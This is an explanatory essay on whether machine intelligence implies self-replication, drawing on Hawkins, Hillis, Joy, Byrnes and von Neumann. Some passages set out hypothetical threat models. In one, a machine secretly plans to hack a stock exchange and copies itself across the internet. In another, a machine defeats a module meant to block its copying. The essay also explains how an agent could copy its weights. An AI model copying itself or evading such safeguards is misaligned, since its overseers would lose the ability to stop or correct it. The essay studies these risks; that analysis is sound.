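# Does Building Intelligent Machines Mean They Will Copy and Improve Themselves?

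## What the question asks

Whether intelligent machines would also copy and improve themselves is a disputed question in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), and experienced computer designers have given opposite answers. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who invented the PalmPilot and later turned to brain theory, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that building intelligent machines and building self-replicating ones are different projects, and that "there is no logical connection whatsoever between them." Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world and predict with it, without any goals of its own, such as a wish to multiply.

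The computer scientist Danny Hillis took nearly the opposite view in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), his response to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He wrote that it is "in the nature of intelligence to grow". He expected thinking machines to be ambitious, to hunger for physical and computational power, and to build successors smarter than themselves. He argued by analogy with governments and corporations, which people designed to serve the common good but which over time developed goals that never quite matched their designers' intentions.

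The analogy is weaker than the claim it supports, because corporations consist of people who bring their own ambitions. How a corporation drifts is therefore little evidence about a machine with no people in it. Hillis predicts growth, ambition and better successors but doesn't discuss copying, while Hawkins's sentence is about replication, so a reader could accept that sentence and much of Hillis's essay. They disagree about ambition, which Hawkins thought machines would lack unless people made the effort to design it in.

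Hawkins was answering a fear that Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, set out in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics. He argued that only states had the money and infrastructure to make nuclear weapons, while the new technologies might need just cheap, widely available equipment. Their products might also copy themselves, and The Register's (2000) news report on the essay identified destructive self-replication as his main concern. An organism or device that copies itself, one becoming two and two becoming four, needs no further help from whoever released it and may not respond to anyone who tries to stop it. *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid's (2001) reply to Joy, quotes his claim that once an intelligent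 robot exists, "it is only a small step to a robot species". Such a species might outsmart people and then deliberately eliminate them.

Much of this fear has nothing to do with intelligence. Brown and Duguid observe that robots might overrun people "willfully", while organisms and nanodevices would do it "blindly", and an engineered bacterium is no less dangerous for lacking intelligence. Hawkins's remark does not address the blind cases. It concerns the claim that an intelligent robot is a small step from a robot species. Brown and Duguid also doubted that claim, partly because they doubted that intelligent robots were near. They wrote in 2001 that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That reason is much weaker now. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that AI systems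 in 2025 solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist.

Brown and Duguid's other argument has held up better. Replication depends on surroundings that supply what the replicator needs, and people can often change those surroundings. They also cite a poll from a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, where experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. But displacement differs from replication, and the poll is weak evidence about either.

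### Four things "implies" can mean

Joy's small step and Hawkins's missing logical connection could both be real, because "intelligence implies self-replication" can mean several things. A household that owns a dog illustrates the differences. By definition, the household owns an animal. Dog hair on the sofa is not logically guaranteed, since some dogs hardly shed and some homes have no sofa, but it is usually there as a by-product of how dogs are made. The household probably owns a lead as well, because its members want to walk the dog safely and a lead is the obvious means. Where legislators have made microchips compulsory, the dog very likely has one for that reason.

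Logical entailment, the relation between owning a dog and owning an animal, is the strictest of these. In this sense, the claim is that an intelligent machine that does not copy itself is impossible, so a single counterexample would refute it. Intelligence and self-replication are logically independent, which means that the presence or absence of one does not settle whether the other is present. A mule learns its surroundings and anticipates what comes next, but it is almost always sterile. A bacterium copies itself but has no brain. A horse both learns and reproduces (a foal is not an exact copy, but it is near enough for this purpose), and a stone does neither.

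The dog hair example corresponds to the claim that whatever mechanism makes a system able to learn and predict also makes it strive to grow or multiply. This is the most natural reading of Hillis's phrase about the nature of intelligence. Counterexamples from logic do not refute the claim, because it is about how minds actually work. It is false if engineers can build a system that learns and predicts without striving. Hawkins believed they could, because he traced human drives to older regions of the brain than the one he thought produced intelligence.

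A machine might instead have a goal and work out that copying itself would serve it. A system with a long calculation to finish might reason that two copies would finish sooner, or that a spare would survive a crash. It would copy itself because doing so is useful, without needing any urge to reproduce. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. The argument applies only if the system has goals, knows that copying would help, and has no easier or safer way to achieve the same end.

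The microchip illustrates a sense of the question that concerns the people around the machine. Companies, armies, researchers or criminals may build machines that copy and improve themselves because they expect to gain by it. If they do, such machines will exist even if intelligence itself doesn't lead to copying. Hillis moves towards this sense late in his essay, when he calls smart machines designing smarter ones "the most important design problem in all of time", which implies that someone is doing the designing. The relevant evidence is about incentives, costs and laws, and about what people have built so far.

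A proof of logical independence leaves the last three claims entirely open, because logically independent things can still be statistically dependent. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 households in a town own a dog, and that 285 of those 300 own a lead. Of the 700 households without a dog, suppose that 35 own a lead. Owning a dog and owning a lead are logically independent, because all four combinations are possible. But 95 per cent of households with a dog own a lead (285/300), compared with 5 per cent of households without a dog (35/700), and statistical independence would require those two figures to be equal.

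As with the dogs and their leads, Hawkins's sentence about intelligent machines and self-replication is compatible with a figure of 5 per cent, 95 per cent or anything between. Someone can therefore fear self-replicating AI without having to refute him, and finding that AI systems often copy themselves would not refute him. A high figure would also not establish why they do it, and the remedy depends on the cause. If copying is a by-product of intelligence, engineers have to change the mechanism. If it is a means that agents choose, engineers can try to change the agents' goals or cut off their access to what copying requires. If it is what builders want, the remedy lies with law and the market.

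### Copying, evolving and improving

The second half of the question needs taking apart too. People often ask whether intelligent machines would "self-replicate and self-evolve", and the phrase covers three processes:

- Self-replication is a system's making a working copy of itself that can do the same in turn, with no one else carrying out the steps.
- Evolution by natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies.
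- Self-improvement is a system's changing itself, or designing its successor, so that it performs better.

Any of them can occur without at least one of the others. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster has improved itself without replicating. A program that makes perfect copies of itself replicates, but the copies cannot evolve by selection because they do not vary. Joy's robot species illustrates replication, and Hillis's machines that build smarter machines illustrate improvement. "Self-evolve" is the most ambiguous term, because evolution happens to populations and requires no foresight, while a machine that redesigns itself acts alone and may plan every change.

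### What an AI model physically is

Joy was thinking of robots, and copying a robot means building another body, which takes motors, metal and somewhere to assemble them. Most AI systems in 2026 are software, which can be copied without building a body.

The core of such a system is a neural network, a program that passes information through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training largely means adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers stored in computer files. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training,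 so a copy costs a tiny fraction of the original.

Kimi K3, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. The cloud provider Vultr lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. At around four bits each, they take up roughly one and a half terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

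Running Kimi K3 takes much more hardware than storing it. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the project behind a widely used program for running models, the easiest way is to split the model across eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips, which are made for data centres. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so the rest must stay readily available. Smaller setups are possible, and smaller models run on much less powerful machines, but someone with a copy of Kimi K3 and only an ordinary laptop has no practical way to run it.

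An instance is running once the hardware has loaded the weights and the software is answering requests. One set of files can start as many instances as there is hardware for. They share the same weights, but each has its own working text, which consists of the instructions it received, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier steps. Shutting down an instance leaves the files intact, and an instance already in memory may keep running after the files are deleted.

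An instance on its own takes in text, images or sound and puts out more of the same. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a language model alone runs no continuing loop and so is not an agent. In this field, an agent is roughly a system that plans and carries out tasks of many steps with little human oversight. The loop comes from the harness, the software around a model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep working on a task. The harness sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, executes any command it contains, feeds the result back and repeats. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

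What counts as part of the harness depends on the definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) names four necessary elements: a loop, without which the system answers once and stops; tools, without which it can neither perceive nor alter anything outside its own text; some management of what enters the model's limited working text; and some check or limit that does not rely on the model's obedience. The last requirement makes sense for engineers who want trustworthy products, but it is best left out when the question is self-replication. A model with a loop, tools and no checks could still run a command that copies files, and would be more worrying than one with checks.

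A model cannot copy itself on its own. It can only output the text of a copying command, and the result depends on whether a harness (the software that runs the model's commands) executes it and what the computer permits. So any claim that a named model "can replicate" is a claim about that model in a particular harness with particular access.

A working copy also requires much more than a copied file. The file has to reach a machine with enough of the right chips and the software that runs the model, along with a harness if the copy is to act, and someone has to keep paying for the electricity. When a company starts a thousand more instances of its model to meet demand, this is assisted copying, because the company's staff and their ordinary software carry out the steps. Self-replication would require the running system to carry out the steps itself, and the new system to be able to do the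 same.

The word "itself" is also less clear for an AI system than for a bacterium, because the agent can be separated from the model it runs on. If an instance starts a second instance from the same weights, but without its notes, tools or current task, it has copied the model but not the agent. An instance could also move its notes and task to a different model, which would preserve the agent without copying the original model.

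## Jeff Hawkins's argument that intelligence does not bring self-replication

Hawkins's sentence about the missing logical connection comes from the eighth chapter of *On Intelligence*, under the heading "Should We Build Intelligent Machines?". He has just compared technologies by how much harm a single accident or misuse could do, with nuclear energy among the worst and the telephone among the most harmless, and he expects intelligent machines to be among the least dangerous. Then he turns to Joy, whose runaway robots remind him of the enchanted broomsticks in the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which grow back from their own splinters. His reply takes one short paragraph. A little further on he answers a different worry, that intelligent machines might turn malevolent. Put together, the two replies run roughly as follows:

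1. Intelligence is the work of the neocortex, which runs one general learning algorithm, and engineers can build that algorithm into a machine.
2. Fear, ambition and desire come from older parts of the brain, and a machine will have nothing like them unless its designers take pains to add them.
3. Neither brains nor computers can directly copy themselves, and machines with brainlike memory will be no different.
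4. People will mass-produce intelligent machines, but mass production is very unlike the way bacteria and viruses multiply.
5. Self-replication therefore does not require intelligence, and intelligence does not require self-replication.

Bacteria multiply without brains, and mules learn but can't breed. These examples are enough to support Hawkins's conclusion that intelligence does not bring self-replication, so someone could accept it while rejecting everything he says about the neocortex. His claims about the neocortex and the drives support a further prediction that intelligent machines, as people will actually build them, won't want to copy themselves or want anything at all. That prediction is much easier to dispute, but it would have to be true to reassure a reader frightened by Joy.

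### The old brain and the new

The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is about 2.5 millimetres thick and, spread flat, about the size of a large dinner napkin. Hawkins explained his theory of the neocortex in early 2025 on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 281*). He starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the regions for sight, touch and language have remarkably similar circuits, even though they do different jobs. Mountcastle inferred that evolution had enlarged the neocortex by repeating one basic unit, the cortical column, and that every column runs the same algorithm.

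Hawkins estimates that a human has about 150,000 columns, each the size of a small grain of rice. As a finger moves over a coffee cup, a column that receives signals from the fingertip learns the cup's shape by storing what the finger feels at each location. The column can then predict what the finger will feel next. Columns connected to other fingers and to the eyes build their own models of the same cup, and the columns agree on what the object is by something like a vote.

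In Hawkins's theory, the neocortex has no wants. He opens *A Thousand Brains* (2021) with a chapter called "Old Brain—New Brain", where the old brain is everything in the skull apart from the neocortex. He imagines a conversation in which the old brain is hungry and the neocortex offers two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the old brain reacts to the tigers and releases chemicals that turn the neocortex away from the field. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would therefore build a machine that could plan the routes but would not feel hunger or fear.

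Many neuroscientists would object to Hawkins's division of the brain into old and new parts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out their case in his review of the book. The neocortex, Hawkins's "new brain", is closely related to the pallium in birds and reptiles, so it is not especially new. Even crocodiles, Hawkins's example of an animal without a proper neocortex, have a pallium. Byrnes cites a comparison by the researcher Tegan McCaslin, who found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with the same number of neurons in these structures. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus also contribute to human intelligence, and Hawkins counts them all as old.

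Byrnes accepts these points but still thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain by function instead of age. One part, the learning subsystem, is useless to the animal at birth and becomes more helpful as it learns. It includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The other part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which steer the learning subsystem towards reproducing and winning allies, and away from cliffs and lions. This division avoids the widely rejected picture of a mammal's brain wrapped around a reptile's, and it keeps the premise Hawkins needs, that an engineer could in principle build the learning subsystem without the other part.

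The new boundary makes Hawkins's argument harder to defend in one respect. He told Rutt that the amygdala is one of the sources of emotion and aggression that his team is leaving out, but Byrnes counts it as part of the learner. Byrnes also thinks that the basal ganglia store learned judgements about which thoughts are worth pursuing. So animals learn much of what they want, as when a person comes to want a law degree. An engineer who gave a cortex-like machine even one simple drive should expect it to acquire many specific wants that nobody installed.

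### Copying by people and copying by machines

The premise about brains and computers was already doubtful in 2004. A desktop computer can't build another desktop computer, but computer viruses were common by then, and a virus only has to copy itself onto a machine that already exists. Hawkins may have included the word "directly" to exclude such cases.

Hawkins weakens the premise later in the same chapter. *Chapter 8*, a university course's outline of the chapter, lists "replicability" among the long-term strengths of intelligent machines, and Hawkins writes that they "could replicate like software". He also describes a smart car whose makers train its memory on real traffic. They could then freeze the memory so that every car off the assembly line behaves the same way.

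People do the copying in the car factory, and Hawkins is right to distinguish this assisted copying from the self-replication of bacteria. With software, the difference is small. An engineer copies a trained memory to a new computer by typing a command, and the trained system could issue the same command if someone had given it access. Whether the system can copy itself therefore depends as much on its permissions as on what kind of machine it is. Intelligence still does not logically imply self-replication, but Hawkins has one less reason to think that a self-replicating machine would have to be a separate engineering project.

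Hawkins defined replication more strictly in a 2021 interview with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts a podcast. He said self-replication means that nothing takes part except the thing that is replicating. His example was a factory that builds factories. It would have to find its own raw materials and energy and run the entire supply chain, and he doubted that anyone would achieve this in the next hundred years. Fridman mentioned Tesla's ambition to turn raw materials into finished cars in a single factory. Hawkins answered that many industries had long pursued that goal, and that it differed from replication.

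A robot species would need something like the factory to reproduce, but a program can copy itself onto a computer that someone else has already built, powered and connected. In the same interview, Hawkins named self-replication, in the physical world or the virtual one, as the next thing people should worry about.

### The map that has no wishes

*Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) records a talk in which Hawkins said that artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous, but the ability to self-replicate is. In "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", the eleventh chapter of his later book *A Thousand Brains*, he treats replication, motivation and intelligence as separate, and judges replication a far greater threat than intelligence. He also rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion there, because a machine would still need time to learn about the world.

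He was blunter with Fridman, saying that an engineered virus could wipe out humanity with "no intelligence required". The prospect of self-replication scared him, but he called the intelligence side "not risky at all". He thought people confuse the two because their model of an intelligent being is the human species, which has also multiplied into the billions. Evolution made humans want to live, and "you don't get evolution unless you're self replicating". On this view, a machine that doesn't replicate can't acquire a survival instinct unless someone builds one in. This doesn't settle whether copying by people could be enough for machines to evolve.

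Hawkins compares any learned model of the world, including an intelligent machine's, to a map, which can help someone reach a town but has no wish to go there. He also draws a comparison with computers. A computer can run programs that its designers never imagined, including viruses, but no program can add a register (a small store built into the processor) to the computer it runs on. Similarly, he argues, designers of intelligent machines can't foresee every use, but they can rule some things out, including the machine coming up with its own goals and disregarding theirs.

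The comparison with the register does not support that. A program can simulate a processor with an extra register and run other software on the simulation, though slowly. More importantly, a goal need not be a piece of hardware. In a system that learns, whatever functions as a goal may be part of what the system has learned, which training changes. Whether training can produce unintended goals is an empirical question, and the fixed layout of a chip is not evidence either way.

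The map is the better comparison, although it fits Hawkins's own theory badly. He told Rutt that a brain can't learn an object without moving the eyes or fingers over it, and that every column in the neocortex, as far as anyone knows, has an output that controls movement. A machine built on these principles has to act to learn, so it needs a way to select where to look next. A simple rule might be enough, such as following the edge of an object, and there is no reason to expect a will to live to emerge from that. In early 2025 the software of Hawkins's non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, did little more than move sensors over objects and recognise them, but Hawkins hopes for robots that can build a habitat on Mars and improvise when they don't have a screwdriver.

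Fridman suggested that an awareness of death might be useful to a machine, because without some urgency it could become lazy. Hawkins replied that an artificial neocortex would have no such desires or emotions. But he granted that one could argue it would be useless without some motivation, and said builders would have to place it in something with a physical or virtual body, goals and safeguards. In 2025 he also told Rutt that somebody has to assign the goals and that this needs to be done with care.

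This is a large concession, because Hawkins's assurance applies only to a model with nothing attached, and he expects builders to attach things to it. People need to know how the whole machine will behave.

Hawkins's debate with Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, concerned the same gap. In *The Future of Intelligence* (2021), an episode of Harris's podcast, Harris questioned him about the "alignment problem", the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the episode, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than humans that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them, and that there must be countless ways to end up in danger despite the makers' best efforts. Hawkins agreed that there were risks, but not existential ones. He thought the worriers were confusing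 intelligence with human traits, including the way humans have treated animals and one another. He said that an intelligent machine would be more like a smart computer, "unless we put some bad things in it", and that people could make bad cars too but don't.

The blogger doubted that cultural norms could be relied on so heavily. Harris's objection seems to me more serious, because it concerns faults that nobody puts in deliberately and nobody can find afterwards, whereas a carmaker can take a brake apart to find what is wrong. Hawkins later told Fridman that Harris was relying on intuition, while he himself was talking about a mechanism he understood and was building. That is a reasonable reply from someone whose design gives each part a known job, but it is reassuring only about that design.

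### Byrnes and the missing component

Byrnes is a useful critic because he accepts most of Hawkins's framework for thinking about the brain and agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. But he believes a cortex-like machine could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, unless people find good new ideas about how to control it.

He begins from a remark of Hawkins's, that nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars only to find them lying around in the sun. The robots therefore need a component that approves or rejects the plans that the cortex-like part comes up with. Byrnes calls it the Judge. If the Judge were itself an intelligent system that understood the world, it would need motives of its own and the problem would start again, so he supposes that it is a fairly simple algorithm written by people. (A commenter suggested a complicated neural network trained only to recognise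 patterns, and Byrnes was open to that.)

Suppose the robot has to build a colony. It needs a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but none is available. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ones even though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes's solution is to work backwards from the goal, as he believes the brain does. The Judge starts with a rule that the colony is good. When the cortex-like part forms a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the Judge records the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as probably good too. The same then happens with the gear and the lubricant.

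Now suppose the robot thinks of building a second robot, because two would finish the colony sooner. The same steps that made lubricant valuable would also make the second robot valuable, even if no engineer had programmed a wish to multiply. The robot may never think of it, or may lack the parts. But Hawkins expects machines to have such aims only if designers go out of their way to add them, and that expectation fails for any machine that can find its own subgoals, which a robot would need to do to be much use on Mars.

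Byrnes reverses Hawkins's phrase, arguing that if people want machines to have any goals at all, they will have to go out of their way to prevent motives such as self-preservation and self-replication. How hard that would be depends on how many goals favour copying. Byrnes takes the general claim that many different goals lead to such motives, called instrumental convergence, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and he illustrates it more than he defends it.

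One of the two ways he says the Judge might fail is that the algorithm might not capture what people want. In his example, a machine runs a company under the rule that only a higher share price counts as good. It makes good decisions for a year or two, while secretly working out how to hack into the stock exchange and copying itself around the internet so that nobody can reverse the damage. The story is not evidence, but it shows how a goal unrelated to copying could lead a machine to copy itself.

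Alternatively, the algorithm might be sound, but the judgements stored along the way might drift from it. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and who plainly approves of doing so. If a human cortex can overrule the drives that shaped it, Hawkins can't take for granted that an artificial one will keep to its assigned purposes. The comparison is limited, though, because people usually resist one drive with the help of another, as when a dieter resists hunger out of vanity. A machine with a single simple drive might have less to resist it with.

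Hawkins addresses the fear that a machine would pursue a goal even when people tried to stop it. He argues that such a machine would have to accept people's first request and ignore later ones, and he asks why anyone would design it that way. It would also have to control enough of the world's resources to keep people from stopping it. He finds both conditions improbable, and he expects engineers to add safeguards, like the system in his car that brakes for an obstacle regardless of what the driver does with the pedals.

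Byrnes considers using this kind of safeguard against self-replication. Engineers might add a module that detects and blocks any copying of the machine's source code. But the module would be simpler than the machine, and a machine with a reason to copy itself would also have a reason to disable or outwit it. A car's automatic brake doesn't face this problem, because the car isn't trying to hit anything. Byrnes would install the module anyway, since it could prevent accidents while the machine was still learning, but he thinks it would keep working later only if the machine's motives favoured keeping it. The alternative is a barrier that even a highly intelligent machine could not break, and he points to a proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues that uses nested airtight boxes, laser interlocks and cages that block radio signals. He allows that this could work, but it is much more elaborate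 than an automatic brake.

### Thinking without wanting

A commenter on the review asked whether the ideal would be a learner with no Judge, an intelligent tool without goals of its own, like the map in Hawkins's analogy. Byrnes answered that he had been very taken with the idea for a month or two. He lost enthusiasm partly because he doubted that people would settle for a tool when they could have robots, and partly because he came to doubt that such a tool could be very competent.

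Byrnes based this on how he thought the neocortex learns. In his view, it contains many small models that compete for influence, and a model gains influence when its predictions come true and when it leads to reward. Without reward, the system has no good way to choose between predictions that come true because it acts on them. If the neocortex controls an arm, "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" are both predictions of this kind, so accuracy can't decide between them. The same difficulty can matter in a tool that isn't meant to move anything, because "when I meet this kind of problem, I will break it into parts" is also such a prediction. Byrnes thought that a system without reward could give immediate answers, as he believed the language model GPT-3 did, but that harder questions require learned strategies for thinking, including when to give up on a dead end.

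If Byrnes is right, Hawkins's separation of intelligence from motive fails in the most capable machines, because something like wanting would be part of what makes them capable. Byrnes offered this as a suspicion and did not want to discourage others from trying to do without reward. Later language models partly support him. Developers have made large gains in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. But models trained only to predict text could already work through some problems step by step when shown an example, presumably because people so often write down their reasoning. And a system that favours lines of thought likely to lead to a correct proof is still very far from one that wants to survive.

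### Does the argument cover language-model agents?

Hawkins titled a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", and his opinion had not softened by 2025. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that most current AI statistically processes large amounts of data, whereas his own project tries to store knowledge as structured models of objects, learned through movement.

Hawkins's logical claim that intelligence does not bring self-replication applies to language models whether or not he is right about them. A language model not connected to a harness can't copy anything, however much it knows.

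Hawkins's prediction about motives, however, depended on engineers reproducing the part of the brain that models the world and leaving out the parts that supply the drives. Nobody builds a language model that way. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, in which people plead for their lives, plan escapes and hope for children, and the model learns to continue such passages. Developers usually then reward it for completing tasks, and someone puts it in a harness and gives it a goal in ordinary words. Nobody removes an old brain at any stage, and nobody can identify the weights where goals would be and confirm that there are none. Hawkins told Fridman that he knew how his machine would behave because he understood its mechanism, but the makers of language models are closer to the people Harris described, who have built something they can't fully follow.

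None of this shows that language models have drives. A model that writes a moving plea not to be switched off may only be continuing a familiar kind of story. But if it writes a copying command and the harness runs it, the files will be copied whether or not a drive prompted it.

Hawkins's low opinion of language models should not reassure him or anyone else about replication. He insists that self-replication requires no intelligence and that this is what makes viruses frightening. By his own reasoning, an agent that could copy its own weights would be frightening for the same reason, even if it were unintelligent by his standards.

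Hawkins has sometimes claimed more than his argument supports. According to an undated Siemens summary of one of his talks, he thinks such machines will be incapable of copying themselves or of evolving without help. In 2004 he argued only that an intelligent machine need not replicate, which doesn't imply that it can't. Researchers can test directly whether intelligent software can replicate itself.

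Siemens also reports that Hawkins wants intelligent machines to preserve human knowledge and spread it around the universe. Machines sent that far would have an obvious use for the ability to make replacements, so the people who sent them would have a reason to provide it. Hawkins told Fridman, however, that nobody should ever create a self-replicating system.

I think Hawkins is right that intelligence doesn't imply self-replication. His prediction that intelligent machines will have no motives of their own is plausible for a machine that only models the world, but he expects people to give such machines goals and put them to work. Whether a machine with goals would try to copy itself depends on whether copying would serve those goals and on what tendencies it acquired in training, and we can't determine either from the anatomy of the brain.

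## What self-replication requires

Hawkins's premise is that neither brains nor computers can directly copy themselves. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to do so. He started from two observations that seemed obvious but contradicted each other. The first was that machines make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain both a full description of the new machine and the equipment to follow it, so complexity should fall with every generation. The second was that animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and complexity has increased over long periods of evolution.

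### A description with two uses

If a machine copied itself from a complete plan stored inside it, the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end, because the plan is part of the machine. Von Neumann met this problem in a concrete form in a model where machines are patterns on a grid of square cells. His method of writing plans used at least two cells for every cell in the rectangle that the machine occupied, plus twelve more. A machine in a rectangle of 100 cells would need a plan of at least 212 cells, which could not fit inside it.

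He presented his solution in a lecture of 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The machine floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple component, and it has four parts:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the components.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without following it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
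- The description is a chain of components that works like a punched tape.

Von Neumann called the first three parts together D. The designer writes a description of D, called I(D), and inserts it into the machine. The controller then starts the constructor, which reads I(D) and builds a second D with an empty slot for a description. Next, the controller starts the copier, which duplicates I(D). Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine, which can repeat the process because it has both D and I(D).

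There is no infinite regress, because I(D) describes only D, the machine with the empty slot. I(D) doesn't need a description of itself, since the copier reproduces it mark by mark regardless of what the marks mean. The definition isn't circular either, because A, B and C can handle any description, so the designer can finish them before writing I(D), which describes them.

Von Neumann's design needs the description to serve once as instructions and once as data to be copied. Living cells use DNA in both ways, and Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) note in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that von Neumann drew the distinction before anyone knew DNA's structure. The order of the steps is less important. In his 1949 Illinois lectures, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the copier first makes two duplicates of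 the description, and the constructor then uses one up. The nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that two sets of instructions are not logically necessary.

He also considered having the machine copy itself by direct inspection. The copier would have to probe each part and watch how it responded, but probing could activate other parts and change the machine before the copy was complete. Working from a description avoids this problem because reading the description doesn't change it.

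An AI model's weights are a description in this sense. The software that runs the model reads them to set up an instance, and an ordinary copy command duplicates the weight files without interpreting them. An agent with access to the files can therefore copy its weights without knowing what they are, just as a bacterium copies its genes.

### A program that prints itself

Programmers meet von Neumann's difficulty when they try to write a program that prints its own text. A command to print some text must contain that text, so the program is always longer than what it prints. This program, in the language Python, gets round the problem:

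```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name s. The text is a pattern for the whole program, with a gap, written %r, where the text itself belongs. In the pattern, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with s and prints the result. The r makes Python restore the quotation marks and write the line break as \n again, so the output matches the program exactly. As in von Neumann's machine, s serves as both the pattern that Python follows and the material that it copies into the gap.

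Such programs are called quines, and their existence follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem means that anything a program can do with another program's text, some program can do with its own. More precisely, for any computable procedure f that takes two inputs, there is a program e that gives the result f(e, y) on every input y, where the first input to f is e's own text. If f returns its first input, e is a quine.

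But f can also do anything else computable. Any program, whether it plays chess or does nothing useful, has a version that does the same job and also prints its own code. Programmers can therefore add self-copying to a program of any ability, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a program to copy itself if nobody has added that feature. A quine is not yet a self-replicator, because someone has to save the printed text and run it.

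### How complicated a replicator must be

Von Neumann thought his design explained why machine tools make things less complex than themselves, while living things can give rise to more complex ones. By complexity, or "complication", he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things. He argued that a machine below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines as complex as itself or more so. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of components, assuming one or two dozen simple kinds of component, but he had no good estimate and knew that the figure depended on what counted as a component.

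Von Neumann claimed only that construction could become explosive above this threshold "if properly arranged", and a machine can be very capable without the right arrangement. The threshold therefore does not imply that machines must start to multiply once they become capable enough, and so does not support Hillis. Cotler and colleagues prove something similar for cellular automata, which are grids where every cell changes according to the same rule, depending on its neighbours. They devised a one-dimensional automaton that can be set up to carry out any computation, but in which no pattern of activity can multiply without limit.

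In Cotler and colleagues' automaton, moving "heads" do the computing, and each head leaves an arrow in every cell it departs from. A head stops when it enters a cell marked by another head, and heads also stop when they come close together. One computer can therefore never pass on what another would need to become its copy. Cotler and colleagues also prove that a stronger kind of universality, the ability to simulate every other cellular automaton of the same dimension, guarantees that self-replicating patterns are possible. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular computer in such an automaton will replicate.

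A self-replicator can be much simpler than von Neumann's design, which could build anything it was given a description of. Christopher Langton showed that self-reproduction doesn't require this ability (Pesavento, 1995, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*). His replicator is a small loop of cells with signals running round it. At a junction, each signal splits into two copies. One continues round the loop, and the other travels down an arm and helps build a new loop. The signals serve as both data and instructions, but they can only build another loop.

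Biological viruses and computer worms replicate without a brain or a model of the world. A virus carries little more than a description of itself and the means to enter a cell, and the cell's machinery builds the copies. A worm scans for computers with a particular flaw, sends them its own file and runs it.

But people wrote the worms, and viruses have a long evolutionary history. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether self-copying programs could arise from random code. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in an adapted version of a very simple programming language, and two of these instructions copied a byte from one place to another. In each round, the software joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited time,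 then separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing in the set-up rewarded copying.

Stable self-replicators appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one example, a short loop read bytes in one direction and wrote them into the neighbouring program in the opposite direction. This reversed the program, but because it was a palindrome, the copy was identical to the original.

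The 2024 paper credited most of these replicators to programs modifying themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari et al., 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, later found that chance alone was enough to produce a replicator. Finding the first one required testing about 5 million programs on average in the interacting soup, and 29 million when every byte was drawn uniformly at random. When roughly half the randomly drawn bytes were instructions, it took only 450,000. Interaction was still necessary for replicators to spread, because an isolated program has no neighbour to overwrite.

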